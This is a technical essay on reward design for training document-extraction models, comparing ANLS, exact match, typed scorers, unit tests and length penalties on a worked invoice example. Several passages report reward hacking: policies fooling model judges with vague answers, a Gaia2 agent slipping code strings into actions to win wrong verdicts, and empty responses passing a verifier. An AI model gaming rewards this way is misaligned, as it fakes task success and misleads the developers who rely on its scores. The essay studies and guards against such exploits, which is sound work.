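*Doc-V* uses the simplest division. It scores ordinary text with ANLS and requires an exact match for identifier-like answers such as dates, counts, phone numbers and emails. Its policy answers questions about long documents by choosing which pages to open. The answer score makes up 60% of the reward, finding the right pages 30%, and a valid format 10%.

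Those examples don't include amounts of money. If the program treats amounts as ordinary text, "7,284.50" still scores 0.875 for the answer and, with the right pages and format, receives a total reward of 0.925. If it treats amounts as identifiers, the total reward falls to 0.40.

Exact match also compares strings rather than values, so "12 March 2026" scores zero against "2026-03-12". Low similarity can come from harmless formatting, so *Doc-V* used GPT-4o to check whether answers with low ANLS meant the same as the gold value when filtering examples for imitation learning, but its reward has no such check.

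Reinforcement learning raised the model's accuracy on LongDocURL, a benchmark it had not trained on, from 53.0 to 56.3. LongDocURL does not use ANLS, so the gain can't come from ANLS giving credit for near misses. But the model was also rewarded for finding pages, and the ablation study did not vary the answer reward, so it is unknown how much exact match contributed.

Nourbakhsh and colleagues choose the rule from the characters in the gold value. Their metric, SMuDGE, uses edit similarity if they are all letters and a right-or-wrong score if they are all digits. For a mixture, it separates the digits from the rest and combines the two scores:

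match score = 11 / (10 / number score + 1 / text score)

The number counts ten times as much as the text, and a wrong number reduces the whole match score to 0. To choose this weight, three annotators looked at 100 answers scored with weights of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. On average, they picked 10 for 86% of the answers.

Splitting numbers this way can lose the decimal point. "1,284.50" counts as a mixture because of its punctuation, and its digits are "128450". The wrong answer "128,450" has the same digits, so only its punctuation lowers its score. If the text part has no cut-off, it scores about 0.92, the same as the correct answer "1284.50". For pure numbers, the metric is designed to accept answers that differ by a factor of 100, a thousand, a million or a billion, to allow for percentages and units, but losing the decimal point on an invoice also usually multiplies the amount by exactly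 100.

Nourbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that the metric has no type for dates or currencies. "12 March 2026" gets a match score of 0 against "2026-03-12" because the digits differ.

In Ferguson and Pennington's benchmark, the schema (the list of fields to extract) specifies a metric for each field, so nobody has to guess the field's type. Status fields must match exactly except for capitalization, so "paid" gets no credit when the correct value is "unpaid". For free text, a language model judges whether the meaning is the same. Amounts can be off by 0.1%, which is about 1.28 on a total of 1,284.50, so "1,285.50" passes even though the buyer would pay 1.00 too much. This margin suits rounded figures in a financial report better than an invoice total.

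Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues (2026) use stricter rules in a different benchmark, also called *ExtractBench*. Their program converts dates to one standard format and collapses repeated spaces. With a few listed exceptions, values must otherwise match exactly, with no numeric margin or model judge. Under the general rule, "Harb0r Paper Supply" scores 0, so even names, where partial credit makes the most sense, don't receive it.

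Some systems check fields by type of page element instead of type of value. *MinerU2.5-Pro* (2026) uses separate rewards for text, tables and formulas. The text reward is still edit distance, so a wrong amount in a paragraph lowers the reward no more than a misspelled word does.

### When a type rule brings near misses back

In *Extract-0*, Godoy (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to extract fields. The reward parses numbers and dates, then grades how close they are to the gold values. A number loses credit in proportion to its relative difference from the gold value and gets none if it is off by more than 100%. A date loses half its credit for every 365 days of error. For other text, the reward compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. The next table applies the number and date rules to the invoice, assuming that the relative difference is a share of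 the gold value.

| Gold value | Answer | ANLS | *Extract-0* rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,284.50 | 7,284.50 | 0.875 | 0 |
| 1,284.50 | 1,234.50 | 0.875 | 0.96 |
| 1,284.50 | 650.00 | 0 | 0.51 |
| 2026-03-12 | 2026-12-03 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2026-03-12 | 2026-04-11 | 0.80 | 0.94 |

The rule catches the large overpayment, but it gives "1,234.50" more credit than ANLS does. It also gives half credit to "650.00", a line-item amount that shares little with the total except its size. Returning the due date as the invoice date loses almost no credit, because the two are only 30 days apart. Closeness in value is useful for an estimate, such as a population figure, but an invoice has one correct total, and paying 1,234.50 leaves a balance unpaid.

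Relative difference also favors low guesses. Suppose a smudged total is equally likely to be "1,284.50" or "1,784.50". The smaller answer scores 0.86 on average and the larger scores 0.81, because the same error of 500 is a smaller share of the larger gold value. A policy trained on this reward could learn to understate totals it can't read. This follows from the formula, but Godoy does not report testing for it.

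Fuzzy matching can also give inexact names too much credit. In Godoy's example, extracting "John Smith" instead of "John P. Smith" scores high, although the middle initial can matter legally.

The reinforcement stage raised the average reward on 1,000 test tasks from 0.507 to 0.573, while the share of outputs that were valid JSON rose from 79.9% to 89.0%. Invalid outputs score 0, so the average for valid ones was about 0.63 before and 0.64 after. Nearly all of the gain therefore came from producing more valid records, and the experiment is weak evidence about whether the values inside them improved.

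### Why does one rule not fit every task?

Whether two strings match can depend on what they are used for. *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025), a report on two models that read images and text, gives the example of "43" and "43.0", which are the same answer to a mathematics problem but different transcriptions of a page. On an invoice, "1,284.5" and "1,284.50" are the same amount, but software versions "1.2" and "1.20" may be different products.

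The GLM team built a separate verifier, a program that scores answers, for each kind of task. The mathematics verifier accepts numbers within a tolerance. The chart verifier does the same except for years, which is sensible because a 1% margin around 2026 would accept any year from 2006 to 2046. For text in charts, it first checks for an exact match and then uses a language model to judge whether the meaning is the same. For questions about long documents, a language model judges the answer without an exact-match check first.

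Transcription still uses plain edit similarity. This is stricter than the mathematics verifier about "43.0" for "43", but more lenient about wrong digits, since "44" for "43" earns 0.5. A developer who trains a model on transcription and then uses it to extract amounts would still have rewarded near misses in the first stage.

Language-model judges also have weaknesses. In pilot experiments, after more than 500 training iterations, the policy answered a counting question with "a correct number between 0 and 10" and a physics question with "a velocity very close to the speed of light". Both answers fooled some judges. The equivalent on an invoice would be to return "the amount shown on the invoice" as the total, which a number parser would reject.

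A bad verifier can also damage performance on other tasks. In one training run, the GLM team combined a carefully tuned verifier for science and mathematics with a poor one for questions about several images. After about 150 steps, the science reward stopped rising and the science benchmarks fell sharply. This suggests that developers should not fix the check on the total while leaving a loose one on the vendor's address, although the run mixed very different tasks rather than fields of one record.

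### Passing tests instead of matching text

The gold value for a full page is a long transcription, which can't be parsed as a single number or date. In *Unit Test Rewards for Document OCR*, Poznanski, Soldaini and Lo (2025) replaced similarity with unit tests, which are small pass-or-fail checks, for olmOCR 2, their system for converting PDF pages into text. A test might check that a phrase appears exactly, that a page number does not appear, that one table cell sits above another, or that two sentences come in the right order.

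Their first argument against edit distance concerns reading order. Suppose a figure caption sits beside an article. A transcription can correctly put the caption before or after the article, but edit distance heavily penalizes whichever order differs from the reference. It may also give partial credit to a version that inserts the caption in the middle of the article, which a reader would find much worse. A test that requires the article's text to continue without interruption passes both correct versions and fails the bad one.

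The second argument is about formulas, which the model writes in LaTeX, a typesetting language. Different code can produce the same formula. In their example, the model whose code is closer to the reference produces a wrong formula, while the other model produces the correct one. The unit test compares the displayed formulas, so it passes only the correct one. The invoice date has the same problem, since "12 March 2026" looks less like "2026-03-12" than a wrong date in the same format does.

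Writing such tests by hand took hours, so Poznanski and colleagues automated the process. A language model recreated real pages as HTML, and a program generated tests from that code. Errors in the recreation do no harm, because the policy reads an image of the recreated page, not the original. This produced 30,381 tests for 2,186 pages, about 14 per page. The main reward is the share of tests passed, so passing four of six tests gives a reward of 0.67.

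The table compares the model after imitation learning with the final version. The scores are percentages of tests passed on the team's own benchmark.

| Part of the benchmark | After imitation | Final |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics papers | 70.8 | 83.0 |
| Tables | 77.9 | 84.9 |
| Several columns | 81.3 | 83.7 |
| Old scans | 45.6 | 47.7 |
| Overall | 78.3 | 82.4 |

The largest gains were in formulas and tables, where the argument for unit tests is strongest. But the last stage also added the synthetic pages and averaged the weights of six trained models, so it is unclear how much the reward contributed. The benchmark uses the same kinds of test as the reward, which gives this method an advantage.

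*Infinity Parser* (2025) combines edit distance with rewards for the number and order of paragraphs. It did about as well on the same benchmark, where its developers report a score of 82.5. The two systems used different data, so comparing their scores doesn't show which reward is better. Poznanski and colleagues leave a direct comparison to future work.

Tests also catch only the errors they cover. For tables, the program picks cells at random, so a wrong digit in any other cell does not affect the score. On an invoice, a developer can test every important field and add a test that the line items sum to the total. Testing for the presence of a phrase is less suitable because it is a containment score. That works when the task is to transcribe the whole page, but it gives full marks when the terms field holds a copied line that includes the phrase.

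### What do stricter checks cost?

Type checking can mark a correct answer wrong. A parser that expects American notation, such as "1,284.50", may fail on "1.284,50" or read it as a little over one. The correct total then scores 0, whereas it would score 0.75 under ANLS.

Dates are harder, because a wrong reading may also be a valid date. "03/12/2026" means 12 March in the United States and 3 December in most of Europe. Swapping the day and month turns 132 of the 365 dates in a normal year into a different valid date. If the correct date is 12 March, a parser that accepts either reading would still give 3 December full credit. Telling the model which format to use is safer. Similarly, when several systems disagree about a field and more than one reading is defensible, Zhang and colleagues make the field's description more specific, for example by adding a format requirement. The model must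 still determine which convention the page uses, but the required format makes its answer unambiguous.

Checking by type also depends on assigning the types correctly. If a developer labels the invoice number 20417 as an amount with a 0.1% margin, any whole number from 20397 to 20437 passes. Parsing invoice numbers as numeric values also removes leading zeros, so "00417" matches "417". A schema helps because it usually lists each field's type, but "string" can mean a name, an address or an account number. Document question answering has no schema, so a program has to infer the type from the question or the gold value.

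Pass-or-fail scores also leave GRPO with more groups in which every answer is correct or every answer is wrong, and these groups give no training signal. In the GLM team's pilot runs, the model reached over 90% accuracy on more than half of the questions after only 200 steps.

The GLM team compensates by sampling more. If a share u of groups gave no signal in the last round, the next round samples about 1/(1 − u) times as many and keeps the most balanced ones. When u is 60%, this means two and a half times as much sampling, and sampling already takes up most of the training time. Testing several fields separately requires less sampling. A five-field record can pass anywhere from none to five of its tests, so two sampled records are less likely to tie.

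*DocPO* (2026) proposes a compromise, making a similarity reward sharper as training proceeds. Near misses receive enough reward early on to guide the policy, but later receive much less than an exact answer. One simple way to sharpen a score, chosen here for illustration, is to raise it to the eighth power, which leaves 1 unchanged and reduces 0.875 to 0.34. In a group with one correct total, one near miss and two unrelated amounts, this lowers the near miss's advantage from +0.86 to +0.02. Sharpening makes little difference in a group with no correct answer, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation.

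### Does checking the page stop copying?

A common safeguard checks that the extracted value appears somewhere in the document. Suppose the Harbor Paper invoice prints its date as "12 March 2026" and also mentions an earlier invoice, INV-20388.

| Field | Answer | On the page? | Usable and correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| total | 7,284.50 | no | no |
| number | INV-20388 | yes | no |
| terms | payment terms net 30 days from receipt of goods | yes | no |
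| date | 2026-03-12 | no | yes |

Checking that a value appears on the page catches a misread total, so it is useful against invented values. It can't stop a model from copying text, because any verbatim passage passes, even the whole page. It also rejects a correct date that the model has converted to the required format. If the check relies on OCR text with the same misreading, it accepts the wrong total, "7,284.50", and rejects the real one.

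Checking the location is more demanding. Nourbakhsh and colleagues find the passage most similar to the answer and measure how far its center is from the center of the gold value, as a share of the page. They call this distance d and combine the result with the match score:

location score = e^(−d / (1 − d))

final score = 0.25 × match score + 0.75 × location score

The location score still gives near misses credit when the match score is 0. The passage most similar to "7,284.50" is the printed total, so the location score is 1 and the final score is 0.75. The paper's example of a misread number, "up to 1z milligrams" for "up to 12 milligrams", also gets 0.75. By the published formula, a wrong number a fifth of the page height from the right one would get 0.58, but the paper reports only 0.01 for such a case, so either the formula or the example seems to contain an error. Developers can remove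 the location credit by giving the match score all the weight.

This location score also doesn't discourage long answers. A copied block centered on the value has a distance of 0, regardless of its size. "The date of the letter is August 1, 1983." gets 0.97 for the gold value "august 1, 1983". That is fair to someone reading the answer, but it would also give a policy little incentive to remove extra words.

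*Doc-V* checks only which pages the policy marks as relevant, using an F-score that favors finding every relevant page over leaving out irrelevant ones. If one of two pages is relevant and the policy can't distinguish them, naming one scores 0.5 on average and naming both scores 0.75. Listing candidates therefore raises the expected score for pages too.

Zhang and colleagues avoid these problems by giving credit for a location, which shows a reviewer where to look, only if the value is also correct. The model's box on the page must overlap an accepted box by at least half, measured as the shared area divided by the total area the two boxes cover. A box around the whole terms line would fail, because "net 30 days" takes up only about a quarter of it. A small box beside a long answer would also fail, because the value has to match.

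For amounts and dates, a parser can reject answers that contain extra copied text, without any location check, if it requires the whole answer to be one valid value. For example, "Total due 1,284.50 by 2026-04-11" fails as a total. A parser that searches the answer for a matching number would accept it, and would also accept a list of every amount on the page. Free text has no such parser, so a clause or an address needs some other limit on extra words.

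## How can excess length be penalized, and a scorer tested before training?

In free text, where no parser can reject extra words, token F1 still gives the whole payment line from the Harbor Paper invoice a score of 0.5. A developer can subtract more for the excess or withhold credit from overlong answers. Either change can introduce new faults, so it makes sense to test the scorer on known answers before training on it.

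### Subtracting the excess length

*EAGER* (Adjali, Liang and colleagues, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to extract events from text. Each event has named roles, such as the attacker and the place in an attack. The model fills each role with words from the text, much as an invoice system fills fields.

One of their six rewards, span precision, starts from the Jaccard index, the measure of word overlap used in CUAD. If the answer contains the whole gold span, the reward also subtracts the excess length. For a gold span of g words and an answer of L words:

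span score = g/L − (L − g)/g, or 0 if the result is negative

If the gold span is "net 30 days", an answer with one extra word scores 3/4 − 1/3, or 0.42, and one with six extra words scores 0. Token F1 gives these answers 0.86 and 0.50. The score reaches 0 when the answer is about 1.62 times as long as the gold span, so an answer can still score above 0 with one extra word for a three-word value, or 24 for a 40-word clause.

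The subtraction penalizes extra words more than missing ones. Suppose again that the annotator was equally likely to choose "net 30 days", "net 30 days from receipt" or "net 30 days from receipt of goods". The middle answer has the highest average token F1, but the shortest has the highest average span score, at 0.68, compared with 0.57 for the middle answer and 0.44 for the longest.

However, the subtraction applies only when the answer contains every word of the gold span. "Payment terms net 30 days" scores 0, but "payment terms net 60 days" scores 0.33, because it lacks "30" and so nothing is subtracted. Subtracting the excess from every answer longer than the gold span would fix this.

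Adjali and colleagues also set the term to zero when an output has no overlong spans, so that it does not interfere with their accuracy reward. Taken literally, this rule gives an exact span 0 and a span with one extra word 0.42, though the published description may be imprecise. The accuracy reward favors the exact span, but *EAGER* divides each reward by its own standard deviation within the group before adding them. If one of four sampled answers is exact and the other three have one extra word, the exact answer gets +1.73 from accuracy and −1.73 from the span term. The other answers' advantages also cancel, so the group provides no training signal about the extra word. Giving exact spans 1 instead of 0 would avoid the problem.

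Adding the term to a baseline that rewarded only accuracy and valid format raised the average F1 over seven datasets from 27.36 to 28.99. This was the largest gain from any single added reward, though the other three came close, with averages between 28.45 and 28.78. Using all six rewards together raised the average to 30.79.

Shorter spans probably did not produce the gain. More than four-fifths of it came from two datasets, one on drug side effects and one of news stories. On the drug dataset, the score for finding arguments rose from 62.4 to 67.1, while the score for also giving them the right role rose from 46.2 to 60.3. Trimming a span does not change its role, and the other added rewards raised the role score nearly as much. Adjali and colleagues also report that span boundary errors were rare and stayed about the same under every combination of rewards.

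A separate reward in *EAGER* discourages listing candidates. It starts at 1 and falls as the model returns more events and arguments than the gold record contains:

over-generation score = 1 − extra items / gold items, or 0 if the result is negative

If five invoice fields have one value each and a model returns three dates for one of them, the output has two extra items and scores 0.6. An empty record scores 1 because it has no extra items, so *EAGER* adds a coverage reward for returning enough items. Every reward combination *EAGER* tested produced fewer extra arguments than the baseline but more missing ones.

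### Length gates for whole pages

A gate multiplies a score instead of subtracting from it. In *OCRia-1 Technical Report*, Rangapur, Jimeno Yepes and colleagues (2026) used gates to train a 4-billion-parameter model that transcribes whole pages. Their reward has 34 components, and the gates multiply seven that score content. One of the seven is the share of benchmark tests that the transcribed page passes, which rewards text for being present but does not penalize extra text.

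For outputs that are too long, the gate depends on a ratio r. With n characters in the output and m in the reference:

r = n / (m + 250/1.5)

The output keeps all its credit up to a ratio of 1.5, then loses it steadily, reaching zero at 4. Another gate reduces the credit of short outputs, but never below 30%, and a third reduces it for repetition. A separate length penalty lowers the reward directly once the output exceeds the reference by 30% or 250 characters, whichever is greater. The table shows the result for a page of 3,000 characters without repetition.

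| Characters in the output | Share of content credit kept | Length penalty before weighting |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 1,500 | 0.97 | 0 |
| 3,000 | 1 | 0 |
| 4,500 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 6,000 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| 9,000 | 0.46 | 1 |
| 13,000 | 0 | 1 |

The scorer doesn't penalize short outputs directly, because Rangapur and colleagues found that such a penalty can make an empty output score higher than half a page. For example, suppose that under their rule for unfinished tables, half a table earns 0.3 and the penalty for leaving it unfinished is 0.5. The half table then scores −0.2, while leaving the table out scores 0. A gate can reduce the 0.3, but not below 0.

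The 250-character allowance keeps short pages from losing credit over small differences, but it makes the gates useless for single fields. If the correct value is "Net 30 days", which has 11 characters, an answer could have 266 before losing any credit. The next table shows what happens without the allowance.

| Answer for the terms field | Token F1 | *EAGER* span score | *OCRia-1* gate | Gate without allowance |
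|---|---|---|---|---|
| terms net 30 days | 0.86 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.98 |
| payment terms net 30 days | 0.75 | 0 | 1 | 0.69 |
| net 30 days from receipt of goods | 0.60 | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |
| payment terms net 30 days from receipt of goods | 0.50 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If a containment score were multiplied by the value in the last column, the whole line would no longer get full marks. It is hard to tell whether the published gates help on pages, because Rangapur and colleagues attribute the model's high benchmark scores mainly to its training data.

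### When a penalty outweighs the score

Adjali and colleagues argue that dividing each reward by its own standard deviation reduces reward hacking, since no single reward can dominate. Rangapur and colleagues got the opposite result with the same kind of normalization. Their policy avoided the penalty for excess formatting by no longer using formatting such as bold and italics. The formatting score collapsed, which lowered the overall score.

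Suppose four sampled records score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and the best one has a trivial fault that carries a penalty of 0.01. If the program subtracts the penalty from the score, that record still ranks first, with 0.89. If the program instead normalizes the score and the penalty separately and then adds them, the best record gets +1.34 for its score and −1.73 for its fault, a total of −0.39, while the second-best record gets +1.02. The update would therefore make the best record less likely because of a trivial fault.

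*OCRia-1* instead uses weights that its developers have to choose by hand. It reduces the weight of a group of components when their scores barely differ between sampled outputs, but never raises it above the chosen level, so small penalties stay small.

### Three rules for reward terms

Rangapur and colleagues test every reward term on constructed answers before training, and they drew three rules from the results.

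A scoring term must return zero when it has nothing to compare. Some of their terms had returned a fixed middle score instead, so an empty answer earned a quarter of the summed score. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) cites an audit that found a similar fault in τ-bench, a benchmark for AI agents, which counted empty responses as successful on some tasks. An invoice scorer that checks whether the line items add up to the total could make this mistake too. The line items in an empty record sum to 0, which matches the total if the program treats a missing total as 0.

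This rule can cause problems on forms with many blank fields. If every comparison with a blank gold value returns zero, a model scores the same whether it leaves the field blank or invents a value. The scorer then needs a separate penalty for invented values, as in ANLS*.

A check on order must require content, because an empty list is always in order. Finally, a check on counts or labels must require correct placement. Otherwise, a model can return the right number of line items with every amount in the wrong row and still score well. Taken alone, the coverage reward in *EAGER* breaks this rule, since it counts events and arguments without checking whether they are right. *EAGER* relies on its accuracy reward to catch the errors.

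### A test set for the invoice

The next table applies the same approach to single fields. It adds a purchase order number field, which is blank on the Harbor Paper invoice. Token F1 uses SQuAD's clean-up, and containment ignores case but keeps punctuation.

The typed scorer parses totals as numbers in American notation and dates as calendar dates, and requires the whole answer to be a single value. For payment terms, it checks for the number of days but gives 0 to any answer more than 1.5 times as long as the gold value. If the gold value is blank, the answer must be blank too.

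| Test | Gold value | Answer | Correct score | Token F1 | ANLS | Containment | Typed, with length limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact answer | 1,284.50 | 1,284.50 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Empty answer | 1,284.50 | (blank) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One digit changed | 1,284.50 | 7,284.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.875 | 0 | 0 |
| Decimal point lost | 1,284.50 | 128,450 | 0 | 1 | 0.63 | 0 | 0 |
| Day and month swapped | 2026-03-12 | 2026-12-03 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
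| Whole phrase copied | net 30 days | payment terms net 30 days from receipt of goods | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| All candidates listed | 2026-03-12 | 2026-03-12 2026-04-11 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Date in another format | 2026-03-12 | 12 March 2026 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total in another format | 1,284.50 | 1.284,50 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| Blank field left blank | (blank) | (blank) | 1 | 0 | undefined | 1 | 1 |
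| Value invented | (blank) | PO-7731 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Every scorer fails at least one test. Token F1 ignores the lost decimal point, gives partial credit for copying and listing, and gives no credit for a correct blank. ANLS gives more than half credit to three wrong values. Containment accepts the copied phrase and the list. It also accepts any value invented for a blank field, because every string contains the empty string. The typed scorer rejects the correct total when it is written in European notation.

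The average score over the seven wrong answers doesn't show these differences. It is 0.31 for token F1 and 0.30 for ANLS, even though the lost decimal point is the only error that gets credit from both.

GRPO compares answers to the same question, so the order of their rewards matters more than the exact scores. A useful test is whether every correct answer to a field scores higher than every wrong one. ANLS fails this test for the total, where the wrong "7,284.50" scores higher than the correct "1.284,50". Token F1 fails it for the date, where the list of two dates scores higher than the correct answer, "12 March 2026".

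Whole records need tests as well. An empty record, swapped keys and a repeated line item would each have exposed a fault described earlier.

### Comparing a loose scorer with a strict one

In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) automates such tests for programs that check mathematics, code and JSON commands. His program generates answers with known faults and runs each through a loose scorer and a strict one. Any answer that only the loose scorer accepts may be an exploit.

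The loose scorers, which he wrote with deliberate bugs, accepted 83% of the wrong mathematical answers and 87% of the wrong JSON commands. The strict ones accepted none. For JSON, which is closest to document extraction, he then added one check at a time:

| Checks so far | Wrong commands accepted, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| Required keys are present | 437 |
| Name of the command is right | 374 |
| Values are right | 187 |
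| No extra keys | 124 |
| No duplicate keys | 62 |
| Output is exactly one JSON object | 0 |

Almost 40% of the wrong commands passed even after the scorer checked the values, so a developer who tests only the values can miss many faults in a record.

Ray also tested existing tools. Math-verify, an open-source checker for mathematical answers, accepted all 40 correct answers and 10 of the 60 wrong ones. In all ten, the gold value appeared in the prose, but the model had not marked it as its final answer. A containment score has the same flaw, although a developer who does not require a marked answer might accept some of the ten. A stricter checker accepted all 40 correct answers and none of the ten, but it could parse only 76% of the outputs, compared with 90% for math-verify.

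A low error rate can also be meaningless. In one test, the validator jsonschema rejected all 80 wrong commands, but only because it could not parse any of them. Developers therefore need to include correct answers in the test set and count parsing failures separately.

In another experiment, a simple search repeatedly kept and varied the highest-scoring answer templates. When the buggy mathematics scorer supplied the reward, the average reward reached 0.97, but only 15% of the answers passed the strict scorer. When the strict scorer supplied the reward, both figures were 76%. The experiment shows that a search guided by reward can find these faults. It doesn't show how quickly a trained model would find them, because the search used ready-made templates and no language model.

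Consistent scoring faults are worse for training than random errors. According to earlier studies cited in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, training with a scorer that makes random errors still produces the right behavior if the scorer accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones. Consistently accepting the same wrong answers can make training stall or collapse.

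### Exploits nobody thought to test

Constructed tests cover only the faults their developers foresee. Ray says that his result of zero false positives applies only to the generated cases. The invoice table, for example, has no test for vague answers like those that fooled the GLM team's model judges.

Language models can help widen the range of tests. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) includes a prompt that asks a model to rewrite a normal response with a specified fault while keeping it natural. The model then labels how much credit each part deserves. This would produce more varied copied phrases and lists than a developer could write by hand. The labels need checking, though, because a mislabeled test can make a good scorer look faulty.

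During training, a model can still find exploits that the tests did not cover. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, tests its verifier by altering correct actions in ways known to keep them valid or make them invalid. An agent trained with the initial version of the verifier as its reward exploited it by putting strings of increasingly complex code into its actions, which led the model judge to accept wrong results. Adding a check on the style of the text stopped this. Few developers would think to test an invoice scorer with program code in the terms field, so someone also has to read the highest-scoring outputs during training and add new exploits to the test set.

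### When the gold value is too short

A length limit is reliable only if the gold value has the right length. Suppose an annotator recorded the vendor as "Harbor Paper", although the invoice says "Harbor Paper Supply". The full name is 1.58 times as long, so it scores 0 under a limit of 1.5, compared with 0.17 under the *EAGER* formula and 0.80 under token F1. If many gold values have this fault, training with either limit would teach the policy to shorten names.

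Such disagreements are common in event extraction. Sharif, Gatto and colleagues argue in *REGen* that exact matching to the annotated spans severely underestimates language models, which often give valid variants. In *Weak Reward Model Transforms Generative Models into Robust Causal Event Extraction Systems*, Da Silva, Yan and colleagues describe the boundaries of causes and effects as inherently ambiguous. They trained a model to approximate human judgments and used it as the reward. This avoids a fixed length limit, but a trained judge's faults can be harder to predict than a formula's.

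Strict penalties can also interfere with training. Lian and colleagues tested three length penalties for emotion words and found that only the strictest degraded the reward.

Developers can check a length limit before training by having a second person annotate some of the documents and scoring those answers against the original gold values. If the limit rejects many of the second annotator's answers, it is too strict or the annotation instructions are too vague. Adding a small allowance helps with short values but also lets some copying through. With ten characters added to the 1.5 ratio, the limit would accept "Harbor Paper Supply" but also "payment terms net 30 days".
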